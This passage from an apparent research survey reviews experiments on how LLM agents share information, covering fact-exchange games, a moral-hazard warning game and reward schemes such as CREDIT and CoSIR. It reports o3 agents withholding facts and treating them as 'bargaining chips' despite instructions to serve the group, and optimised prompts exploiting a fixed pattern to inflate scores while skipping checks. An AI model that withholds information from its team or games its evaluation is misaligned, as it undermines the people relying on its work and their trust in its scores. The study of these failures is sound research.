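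The game lasts 20 rounds, and the agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent can send as many requests, facts and finished tasks as it likes. A public directory lists who holds each fact. A sender keeps its own copy and can send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task at no cost to the sender.

Each agent's instructions are to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue, $W = \sum_j R_j$, where $R_j$ is the revenue from agent $j$'s own tasks. Sending a true fact leaves the sender's own revenue $R_i$ unchanged and can only raise $W$. An agent that follows the instructions therefore always shares, while an agent that considers only $R_i$ has no direct reason to share or to refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap. An agent here gains nothing directly from silence, unlike a partner that protects its own payment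 by withholding proof of its low quality.

Under the best policy, each agent asks the listed holders for every fact it lacks, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. A request in one round leads to a finished task in the next, so 20 rounds allow ten such cycles, and ten agents with two tasks each finish about $10 \cdot 2 \cdot 10 = 200$ tasks. A program that follows this policy averaged 204, slightly more because facts spread and some later tasks need fewer requests.

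The table shows eight models' performance as a percentage of this ceiling, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from a further test in which software took over one side of the exchange.

| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
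| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between output and a general capability rating. With only eight models, the 95 per cent interval around that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

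### Unwilling or unable

A team can fail because its agents don't answer requests, or because they ask the wrong agents and forget to submit finished tasks. If software sends every useful request, the team's result depends mainly on whether agents answer, while if software truthfully answers every request, the result depends on whether agents ask the right agents and submit their finished tasks.

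Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly fell short through inability. Its teams reached 86 per cent of the ceiling when software made the requests, but only 26 per cent when the agents had to make them. o3 showed the reverse pattern. Its agents asked and submitted almost perfectly when every request was certain to be answered, but its teams stayed at 15 per cent of the ceiling when the answers had to come from other copies of o3. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information.

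The evidence is strongest for o3. The other two models did much worse with automated requests than with no help, and o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent. Removing an obstacle should not lower performance, so the automation must have changed something else. Perhaps the stream of requests distracted the agents, or they answer more readily in a conversation that a teammate started. Withholding does not fully explain o3's results either. With automated requests, its agents submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which they already had all the facts, whereas they submitted every such task when software supplied the replies.

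### Protocols, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. The first added an explicit protocol to the prompt, which told agents to request what they need, send what others ask for and submit at once. The second paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each fact sent. The third hid the board showing every agent's revenue, public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The table again gives percentages of the ceiling.

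| Model | Unaided | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. The bonuses can be substantial, since they total 40 per cent of a task's revenue when the task needs four facts from other agents.

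Yadav and colleagues argue that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. The results fit this only loosely, because GPT-5-mini, which the automation test classes as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The two remedies also overlap. The protocol includes an instruction to answer requests, so it can change an unwilling agent's behaviour too, and a bonus for sending facts is a strong hint about what the designer wants.

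Hiding progress helped most of the weaker teams, possibly because the revenue board had led agents to compete. But the change removed three things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell from 132 tasks to 112, a difference within the margin of error.

The ranking of the models stayed about the same in games of 10 and 30 rounds. With 20 agents, Yadav and colleagues report a collapse in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. However, their figures for the larger teams match total output divided by 400, which is a different measure. As a share of the ceiling, the output of six models changed by less than nine percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 14 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 25.

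### What the written thoughts can show

Every turn, each agent also had to write "private thoughts" that the other agents couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding facts, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a fact a "great bargaining chip", although the game has no market.

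This suggests that o3 treated the exchange as a negotiation, but it is weak evidence of motive. The agent must include its thoughts in its answer and is prompted to explain its strategy, so the thoughts may justify a choice instead of causing it, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. The search also counts every use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones such as planning to leverage the directory. And it found almost no such language from o3-mini, which is in the same group as o3 in the automation test.

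Bargaining may be reasonable for an agent that cares about its own revenue. If the others share only in exchange for something, an agent that gives its facts away has nothing left to trade. Sharing doesn't directly reduce an agent's revenue, but it might do so indirectly over 20 rounds with partners who bargain. However, bargaining clearly hurt the group's revenue, which the agents were prompted to maximise.

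### Moral hazard in teams

In the second experiment, the agents start without the useful fact, and one of them now has to give something up to find it. Economists use the term moral hazard when effort is a burden to an agent and others can't properly observe it. So an action is hidden rather than a type.

Suppose two agents split their output equally, and each can make an effort that gives up 3 of its own payoff to add 4 to the output. Each effort would leave the pair better off by 1. But the agent that makes it gets back only half of the extra output, or 2, so neither agent makes the effort.

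Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982. Let $Y(e_1, \dots, e_n)$ be the team's output when agent $i$ makes effort $e_i$ at a private cost $c_i(e_i)$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the agent's share of the output. More effort benefits the team as long as

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i} > c_i'(e_i),$$

but the agent stops as soon as $\alpha_i\, \partial Y/\partial e_i$ falls to $c_i'(e_i)$. The two stopping points coincide only if $\alpha_i = 1$. Every agent would have to receive the full value of each extra unit of output, but the shares of a single output add up to 1.

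Holmström showed that no rule for dividing all the output among the agents generally leads to efficient effort in equilibrium. Sequential-Groves payments, which give each agent the group's whole reward, have the same budget problem. Alternatives include monitoring the agents, letting an outsider keep part of the output, and penalising the whole team when output falls short.

### A warning that helps only the partner

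*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this into a text game for two agents. Each has to choose one of four options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and the right choice is the most valuable of the others. In one example, the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the first is unsafe, so the agent should pick the one worth 8.

Each agent can look up its partner's unsafe option but not its own. Looking it up deducts $k$, normally 0.10, from the agent's payoff and means giving up an easy question worth 0.35. The agent can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, both agents choose an option. A right choice earns an agent 0.15, and if both are right, each receives another 0.50.

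These payoffs assume that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. If both look up, each gets $0.15 + 0.50 - 0.10 = 0.55$. If neither does, each gets 0.35. If only one does, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets $0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50$. Both looking up and neither looking up are therefore equilibria. An agent gains by looking up only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will too. In a version with ten agents, where all ten must be right, it has to be 98.8 per cent sure of each of the others.

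Looking up lowers an agent's payoff by $k$, so each agent gets $0.65 - k$ when both look up. If one of them switches to the easy question, it gets 0.50, so mutual help stops being an equilibrium once $k$ exceeds 0.15. Mutual neglect gives each agent 0.35, so mutual help remains better for both until $k$ reaches 0.30. When $k$ is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would therefore benefit from a binding commitment to look up, since without one each has an incentive to switch.

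### The threshold share

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script and varied the tested agent's share $\alpha$ of the team reward, which is worth 1 in total. The script always gives the agent the warning it needs, so the agent earns 0.15 for its own choice in either case. The team succeeds if and only if the agent looks up its partner's unsafe option. Its two possible payoffs are

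$$U(\text{look up}) = 0.15 + \alpha - k, \qquad U(\text{easy question}) = 0.15 + 0.35.$$

Looking up pays more for the agent if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needs more than 45 per cent of the team reward. For the pair, looking up is worthwhile at every cost Malenfant tested, from 0 to 0.40. The pair gains the team reward of 1 and the partner's 0.15 and loses $0.35 + k$, for a net gain of $0.80 - k$.

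Five models, prompted to maximise their own payoff, each made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The table shows how often they looked up the fact when their share was 0.05 below the threshold, at it, 0.05 above it, and anywhere below it.

| Model | 0.05 below | At threshold | 0.05 above | All cases below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
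| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 15% | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 67% | 79% | 99% | 70% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

For each cost, Malenfant estimated the share at which a model looks up half the time and compared it with $0.35 + k$. The average error was 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. These errors are about as small as the test can measure. Because the nearest shares tested are 0.05 apart, even a perfect maximiser would show an error of 0.025 if it always looked up when indifferent, or never did. Nemotron's error thus comes almost entirely from how it handles ties.

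Opus's small error is misleading because Opus helps more often when its share is further below the threshold, although it usually follows its own payoff close to it. Muse and Fable look up more than half the time in every combination, so they have no measurable threshold. Muse still responds to its share, while Fable hardly does.

Arithmetic errors don't explain the difference, because when Malenfant asked which action pays more, four of the models were always right and Nemotron was right 99.7 per cent of the time. In a typical explanation, Fable noted that the easy question would earn it 0.05 more, but wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Opus sometimes gave similar explanations, and Muse's went back and forth between its own payoff and its partner's safety.

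These explanations have the same weakness as o3's thoughts, because the prompt asked for one line that checked both the payoffs and either safety or format. The game also calls the bad option "unsafe". Models trained to avoid harm may be reacting to that word more than to the partner's loss, so a version about a slow delivery, for example, might produce fewer sacrifices.

### Two copies playing together

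In the full game, the partner was another copy of the model. At the normal cost, Sol's teams succeeded in every game, Opus's in 78 per cent, Muse's in 22 per cent, Nemotron's in 20 per cent and Fable's in none. Fable looked up the fact only 27 per cent of the time, although it had almost always done so for the scripted partner. One reason may be that looking up the fact no longer guarantees success, because the partner has to help as well.

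Formatting errors also affect the scores. Fewer than half of Muse's and Fable's agents followed the required format at every stage. If an agent's final answer is unreadable, the software picks the most valuable option for it, which in the standard game is always the unsafe one. Fable's score of zero therefore reflects both unwillingness and failures to follow the protocol.

Sol's agents cooperated more than their individual incentives would sustain. At costs of 0.20 and 0.25, they looked up the fact about 80 per cent of the time, even though mutual help isn't an equilibrium at those costs. At 0.40, where the pair does better with the easy questions, they looked it up only 4 per cent of the time.

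Opus's success rate fell to 31 per cent with three agents and to zero with six or more. Sol's teams of ten still succeeded 69 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent expected if each agent were independently right 96 per cent of the time.

Malenfant also tested a weak form of monitoring, a standard remedy for moral hazard, by showing who wrote each warning. The monitoring was weak because the names didn't affect anyone's reward. Among the three open-weight models that could play the game reasonably well, the average success rate was 8 per cent with names and 19 per cent without, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

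### How better prompts made looking up disappear

Malenfant next tried to improve the teams with GEPA, a method in which a model reads scored samples of its own earlier play and proposes new instructions for itself. The software keeps the versions that score better. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the share of agents that looked up a fact fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

The explanation is that Malenfant deliberately made the most valuable option the unsafe one in every game. This pattern is visible only in scores from many games. All three of Muse's optimised prompts told the agents to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next one. The agents could then answer the easy question as well, for a score of $0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1$, compared with only 0.55 for looking things up honestly. Part of the improvement came from better formatting, since all the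 agents now followed the protocol.

To confirm the explanation, Malenfant kept the optimised prompts fixed and changed how the unsafe option was chosen. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the values, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5 per cent. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero, because the agents kept avoiding the best option even though it was now safe. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89 per cent of the first set of games and 100 per cent of the second, mostly after looking up the facts.

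Opus illustrates this even better. Its three optimised prompts all reached 100 per cent on the original pattern, so team success on those games could not distinguish them. When the pattern changed, the prompt that had the agents look up every fact stayed at 100 per cent, while the two that relied on the shortcut failed just as Muse's did.

As long as the pattern holds, looking up the facts lowers the score and adds nothing, so GEPA found the better policy for the score it was optimizing. The shortcut is a fault when the designer needs the agents to check the facts because the pattern might change.

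### CREDIT

Malenfant's remedy is called CREDIT, short for Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer. It still uses GEPA to propose new instructions but changes how it trains and judges them:

1. For each training case, CREDIT creates four versions that look identical. In each agent's set of options, either the most valuable or the second most valuable is unsafe. No rule based on the visible values can be right in all four.
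2. It replays each version with the agent looking up the fact and with the agent answering the easy question, and compares the team's scores.
3. It gives credit for looking up only if the agent does so in all four versions and gains by it even in the worst one.
4. It trains one skill at a time: deciding whether to look up, writing the warning, and using a warning. In these stages, software plays the other parts correctly. A last stage trains everything together.

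If $h$ is one of the four hidden versions and $R$ the team's score, the credit for an agent that always looks up is

$$C = \max\Big\{0,\; \min_h \big[R(\text{look up}, h) - \max_a R(a, h)\big]\Big\},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers to the easy question.

With CREDIT's prompts, Muse and Opus looked up, passed on and used every fact, and each succeeded in all 576 of its test games across the three patterns. Three smaller open-weight models ended with success rates of 26 to 42 per cent on the original pattern. One of them, OLMo-7B, looked up 99 per cent of the facts and nearly always reported them correctly, but its agents often failed to act on the warnings.

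Training a model's weights can leave similar gaps. After Malenfant trained the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B on examples of good play, its agents looked up facts 75 per cent of the time instead of almost never, but its teams still succeeded in less than 1 per cent of games. The same training raised SmolLM3-3B's success rate from 1 to 65 per cent.

The credit formula seems to have helped the two strongest models little. If both agents look up, the team scores 0.55. If one answers the easy question instead and its partner guesses right, the team scores 0.775. A lucky guess in one of the four versions therefore makes the smallest gain negative and the credit zero. In Opus's last training stage, the credit was zero in all 32 validation cases, and the prompts passed anyway because the stopping threshold doesn't require any credit. The identical-looking versions and the separate stages probably provided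 most of the benefit.

CREDIT also makes agents look things up when they don't need to. If the least valuable option is always the unsafe one, an agent can take the most valuable one without looking anything up. Opus, with its original prompt, did this and succeeded every time with almost no lookups. With CREDIT's prompts, it kept paying for every fact and scored 0.55. In other games, CREDIT sometimes improved the intended behaviour but worsened the result. When OLMo-7B's agents shared a limited resource, the rate of efficient use rose from 2 to 29 per cent, but team success fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent.

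### Instructions, payoffs and behaviour

o3 and Fable departed from their instructions in opposite directions. Yadav and colleagues told o3 to serve the group, but it often bargained for itself. Fable, which Malenfant told to maximise its own payoff, helped its partner in ways that lowered that payoff. Sol and Nemotron followed the same instruction almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that they would be selfish if asked to serve a team. A designer therefore can't predict cooperation from either the payoffs or the prompt alone.

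The two experiments are most alike exactly at Malenfant's threshold, where helping leaves the agent's own reward unchanged, much like sending a fact in the first experiment. At the threshold, Opus and Fable always helped, Sol helped 69 per cent of the time and Nemotron 3 per cent. When an agent's own reward is the same either way, the outcome seems to depend on each model's habits. A small bonus is enough to break the tie. Below the threshold, a bonus has to cover the agent's whole loss to work on a model like Sol or Nemotron. That loss is 0.10 with an equal share of the team reward and a cost of 0.25.

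Yadav and colleagues tested models from 2025, and neither experiment includes the newest models. Wider comparisons suggest that the link between capability and cooperation depends on the developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 38 games. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70 per cent. OpenAI's models cooperated between 1.5 and 54 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from one generation to the next. However, these are mostly strategic games, so a low rate of cooperation may be a sensible response to the payoffs.

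A high rate can also be misleading. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies groups that must reach a shared target to avoid a collective loss. When the prompt states the target and the number of rounds, an equal split is easy to infer, and a model that just repeats this split looks cooperative. But the group often misses the target if one partner stops contributing in the last round and the others contribute exactly their fair share.

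Both main experiments make communication unusually easy because the facts have labels, the agents know who holds them or whom to warn, and one short message is enough. Real teams often have to work out which of their observations matter to someone else. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), agents see different views of the same maze and exchange messages before acting. The paper argues that they need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found that agents with partial views exchanged and combined too little information and made errors in reasoning and mathematics, although discussion sometimes helped them catch mistakes. A bonus for sending facts or a rule to answer every request does not teach an agent which facts are worth sending. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable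 Information Rewards* (2026) tries to train that skill directly.

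## Training language models to share information

A team of language models can fail even when every agent is willing to share, because no agent is told which facts the others lack. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) measured this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. In one, four agents choose where to take shelter. All four are told that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each is also told one private fact. The river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but no single fact rules out either.

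In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that all the agents have favour a wrong option. Nobody tells the agents that they know different things. Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts.

On a subset of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent when software made every agent state all its facts in the first round. The agents could therefore use the facts but hadn't brought them up. Under another protocol, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This raised accuracy to 80 per cent without forcing full disclosure.

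Training could make such a protocol unnecessary, but rewarding only the final decision gives little information about which message helped. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Keru Chen, Sen Lin and colleagues instead score each message, using a method they call CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards).

### Team surprisal

CoSIR trains models on a game. A table gives four options a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes. Two to four agents each see part of the table and must find the option with the highest total. The software discards tables with ties for first place.

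Let $K_i$ be what agent $i$ has seen or heard. The software treats every table with a single best option as equally likely at the start, and computes the probability that option $y$ is best:

$$P(y \mid K_i) = \frac{\text{number of tables that fit } K_i \text{ and make } y \text{ best}}{\text{number of tables that fit } K_i}.$$

If $y^*$ is the option that is actually best, the team surprisal is

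$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i).$$

It is zero when each agent's evidence proves which option is best. The software never uses a probability below 0.0001, so that the logarithm stays finite.

Suppose only agent 1 knows that option A has a safety rating of +1. If it shares this, the probability that agents 2 and 3 assign to the correct option rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Each listener's surprisal falls from $-\log_2 \tfrac14 = 2$ bits to $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit, so the fact is worth two bits to the team. The team gains nothing when an agent repeats the fact to others that already know it.

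The measure depends only on how many times more likely the correct option becomes. A rise from 1/100 to 1/50 is also worth one bit, although the listener would still almost certainly choose wrongly.

### Rewards for sharing, asking and using

The reward for a true statement is the drop in team surprisal, minus 0.01 to discourage repetition. The speaker must have seen the rating or heard it from a teammate. Each listener misses an ordinary message with probability 0.3, so the software multiplies the drop by 0.7. The reward for the two-bit fact is therefore $0.7 \cdot 2 - 0.01 = 1.39$.

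An agent gets no reward for inventing a rating, even if the rating happens to be true or pushes the team towards the right option. It loses 0.05, plus any damage the rating does. If the rating lowers the probability of the correct option from 1/2 to 1/4 for each of two listeners, the agent loses $1.4 + 0.05 = 1.45$. An agent that faithfully repeats a teammate's false report loses only 0.01.

True facts can also mislead for a while. The best option may have one poor rating, and sharing that rating first makes the option look worse. Chen and colleagues set the information reward to zero in such cases, so the speaker loses only the 0.01. Similarly, under their rule for dividing credit within a message, if one fact misleads and all the others help, the others together earn what they would have earned without the misleading one.

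This leaves a small incentive of 0.01 to omit facts that count against the option the speaker thinks is best. But if a teammate asks for such a fact, the speaker loses 0.10 by ignoring the request, so answering is better.

An agent receives a reward for a request equal to the drop in surprisal that a truthful reply would bring to everyone except the agent replying, up to two bits. The reward doesn't depend on whether a reply comes, but the software reduces it if the agent that holds the fact may not get another turn. An agent loses 0.10 for requesting something it has already seen or that nobody knows.

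Finally, agents privately choose an option and add up the ratings they know. If agent $i$ chooses $\hat y_i$, it earns

$$P(\hat y_i \mid K_i) + \tfrac14 \times (\text{number of correct totals}).$$

An agent that chooses an option with a 1/2 probability of being correct, given the evidence, and gets two of the four totals right earns $\tfrac12 + \tfrac24 = 1$. The first term rewards the choice for how well it fits the evidence, whether or not the option turns out to be correct.

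### Learning from self-play

One model plays all the agents. At each turn it writes 16 possible messages. The software scores them all and continues the conversation with one chosen at random. Training then makes high-scoring wording more likely and low-scoring wording less likely, using a variant of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each score applies only to the relevant part of the message, so a useful fact and a pointless question in the same message receive different feedback.

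Models rarely ask useful questions early in training, so the software adds a few written examples. It also trains the model to reproduce its original answers to general prompts, which helps preserve its other abilities. Training consists of three rounds of 60 games each and takes about 15 hours.

### Seven other tasks

Chen and colleagues trained three small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B-it, and tested them on seven tasks outside the training game. They also trained versions rewarded only for the team's final result. Each table cell gives the score before training, after training on the final result alone, and after CoSIR.

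| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench: combine private facts to choose an option | 64.2 / 67.3 / 75.0 | 64.6 / 66.5 / 71.9 | 33.9 / 41.2 / 40.0 |
| SILO-Bench: compute a result from divided data | 63.5 / 68.3 / 68.9 | 67.0 / 68.5 / 73.8 | 33.3 / 34.0 / 39.0 |
| SplitQA: link facts from two agents' documents | 57.5 / 57.5 / 60.0 | 57.5 / 57.1 / 57.9 | 20.0 / 17.9 / 28.2 |
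| MathChat: solve problems with feedback from a program | 78.5 / 79.6 / 82.5 | 75.0 / 76.6 / 76.6 | 70.5 / 67.0 / 74.5 |
| BenchForm: answer correctly under peer influence | 49.8 / 51.8 / 53.1 | 46.2 / 41.9 / 47.7 | 45.1 / 45.1 / 45.7 |
| Einstein Puzzles: solve puzzles with divided information | 3.6 / 4.3 / 6.3 | 5.4 / 4.3 / 7.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Collaboration Tax: coordinate divided work | 35.5 / 35.0 / 38.8 | 17.4 / 20.0 / 22.2 | 5.4 / 6.0 / 8.2 |

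CoSIR raised the average score by about 4.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for Qwen3-4B and 4 for Gemma. Training on the final result raised it by 1.6, 0.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. Scores often varied by several points between test runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but all 21 averages rose with CoSIR.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from team surprisal. CoSIR also rewards correct sums and scores every candidate message, while the other version gets only one result per discussion. BenchForm involves no new discussion, and MathChat pairs the model with a program. The gains there can't come from sharing more facts with other agents.

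HiddenBench is also more like the training game than it looks, because in 45 per cent of training games the shared ratings favour a wrong option and the agents' private ratings correct the error. The model still has to transfer what it learned on numerical tables to ordinary text.

Two methods that add reasoning at test time did better on some tasks. In one, before speaking, agents write down what they think their teammates believe. In the other, called TalkHier, they draft, review and revise each message. TalkHier had the best BenchForm score with all three models, but both methods lowered the total score for the two smaller models.

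### What changed in the conversations

On HiddenBench, the share of private facts that agents disclosed rose from 68.5 to 74.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5 to 33.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9 to 15.3 for Gemma. The measure counts a fact only if a message contains at least 60 per cent of the fact's main words, so it can miss paraphrases. Missed paraphrases may explain why the two Qwen models scored almost the same before training despite very different disclosure rates.

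In one HiddenBench task, a team of four agents chooses a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two of the Qwen3-8B agents did not mention that one warehouse had lost its generator and that only Hilltop Storage had a full staff. The whole team chose a warehouse that had lost half its roof. After training, the agents shared both facts in the first round and all chose Hilltop, the correct answer.

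A language model judged the conversations and found that agents ignored teammates' input in 22.8 per cent of them, down from 26.3 per cent before training. But it found withheld information in 18.7 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent before training. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions changed by less than one point.

### Without the full table

The training software can reward honesty because it has the full table, so it can check which option is best, which statements are true and who has seen what. With old medical cases, for example, a designer might know only the final diagnosis and reward messages that make it seem more likely. An invented symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis could then receive as much reward as a real one.

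Agents can sometimes check one another's reports by sharing their raw data, but this works only if the data they post is real. In a SILO-Bench example, a trained agent reported that a word didn't appear in its list, although it appeared twice. When the agent later posted the list, a teammate corrected the count.

Peer prediction rewards agents according to how their reports compare, so it can be used without knowing the correct answers. The version in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) also gives no average reward to agents that always give the same answer. It adds a point when two agents' reports on the same item match and subtracts a point when their reports on different items match. In the earlier cat-and-tiger example, where both agents are right 90 per cent of the time, honest reports match 82 per cent of the time on the same image and half the time on different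 images. Honest reporting therefore scores $0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32$ on average, while always saying "cat" scores $1 - 1 = 0$.

Learners may also come to report truthfully on their own under such payments. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) describes a self-reinforcing process in which two agents become more likely to keep reporting truthfully after earning a lot from truthful reports.

However, the agents must have at least one item in common. Each fact in a hidden profile is known to only one agent, so there is no second report to compare with the first. Peer prediction could still help if other agents knew something related, but the planner would then need to know how their facts were related.

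CoSIR also doesn't test what happens when agents want different outcomes. Its sharing reward works like the difference rewards described earlier, since during training an agent receives what its message adds for the others. An agent with its own stake in the outcome would therefore still share the two-bit fact if it gained less than 1.39 by staying silent. But agents no longer receive this reward after training. A trained model may keep sharing out of habit, but none of the seven tasks tests whether it would do so when it benefits from hiding a fact. Further training on separate rewards could also undo the habit.

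### Truthful self-play

Earlier researchers had also rewarded honesty during self-play. *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play* (2021) trained two bots to book trips and rewarded the passenger for telling the truth, so that the bots wouldn't develop a secret language. Ohsawa's *Truthful Self-Play* (2021) addressed the harder case in which agents have separate rewards and may gain by lying.

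In Ohsawa's example, two agents each guess a hidden bit. Each agent sees the bit with probability $\lambda$, and they exchange messages before guessing. If both are right, each gets $c$. If only one is right, it gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both are wrong, they get nothing. When only one agent knows the bit and the other trusts its message, the informed agent gets $c$ by telling the truth and 1 by lying. If $c$ is below 1, self-play therefore pushes the informed agent towards lying.

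With $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, honest messages give the pair an average total of 0.81, while lies that the partner believes give 0.31. But Ohsawa's calculation assumes that the partner keeps believing the messages. A partner that came to expect false bits could reverse them. If the messages lost all meaning, the average total would be 0.56.

Ohsawa's remedy adds a second reward based on peer prediction. When agent $i$ sends message $z_i$ and agent $j$ then takes action $a_j$, agent $i$ gets the score

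$$\ell_{ij} = \log \pi(a_j \mid z_i).$$

All agents share one policy $\pi$, so the software can compute the probability that $\pi$ assigns to $a_j$ given only $z_i$. It subtracts the average score from each score so that the results add up to zero and leave the group's total reward unchanged. It then multiplies the results by a weight $\beta$ and adds them to the ordinary rewards.

If agent $j$ saw the bit and acts on it, a false message from agent $i$ predicts $j$'s action badly, and $i$ loses. But if $j$ knows nothing and follows the message, a lie predicts $j$'s action as well as the truth does. The score can therefore detect a lie only when the receiver has its own information, a weakness with private facts that it shares with other forms of peer prediction.

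Ohsawa's claim that self-play converges to the highest possible total if $\beta$ is large enough seems too strong. The proof assumes that the receiver acts as if it knew what the sender knows, which fails when the receiver has been misled. Gradient learners can also settle on a poor outcome even when they have no private information, as in the earlier game where they ended up with 0.9 instead of 1.

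In experiments with a traffic game, the average total cost fell from 17.5 to 12.8 with ten cars and from 216 to 133 with twenty. In a hunting game, where predators that reach the prey split the reward, the average total cost fell from 1.03 to 0.69 with three predators, but only from 2.44 to 2.34 with five. Each figure is an average of just three runs.

### Selecting one convention

Honest agents can still fail if they follow different conventions. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, study language models that have private histories and a shared public record. Such a team may have several equilibria, and learning can switch between them. Xie and colleagues add a reward for randomness, so that each agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

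$$\exp\big(Q_i(a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the action's expected value to agent $i$. A higher temperature $\alpha$ makes choices more random. They prove that only one equilibrium remains if $\alpha$ is greater than $L_c$, a measure of how strongly the agents' choices depend on one another.

In the smallest example, two agents get 1 if both choose left, 0.7 if both choose right and 0 otherwise. The game has three equilibria at low temperatures but only one above a temperature of about 0.26. Just above that temperature, each agent chooses left about 97.5 per cent of the time, and their average payoff is 0.95. A more general version of the proof guarantees a single equilibrium only above 0.425, where the average payoff would be about 0.75.

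Under further smoothness conditions, learning converges quickly to the selected equilibrium, and total regret stays bounded however long learning continues. But this regret is measured against the selected equilibrium, which may not be the best one. In the three-option game with outcomes of 1 and 0.9, whenever the temperature is high enough to leave only one equilibrium, that equilibrium favours the 0.9 outcome.

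The guarantee can even rule out communication. In the two-move card game, Player 1 can signal its card with either of two equally good codes. Swapping the cards turns one code into the other without changing the game. If the temperature is the same for both cards, a unique equilibrium must stay the same after the swap, so Player 1 can't use either code in it and its move reveals nothing about its card.

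Xie and colleagues tested two versions of DICE. The first leaves the language models unchanged and learns which settings to use when they generate text, while the second trains the models themselves. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points and the second by 8.5. Some of this gain comes from making several attempts and choosing the best. With one attempt each, the first version beat three agents with fixed settings by 1.3 points.

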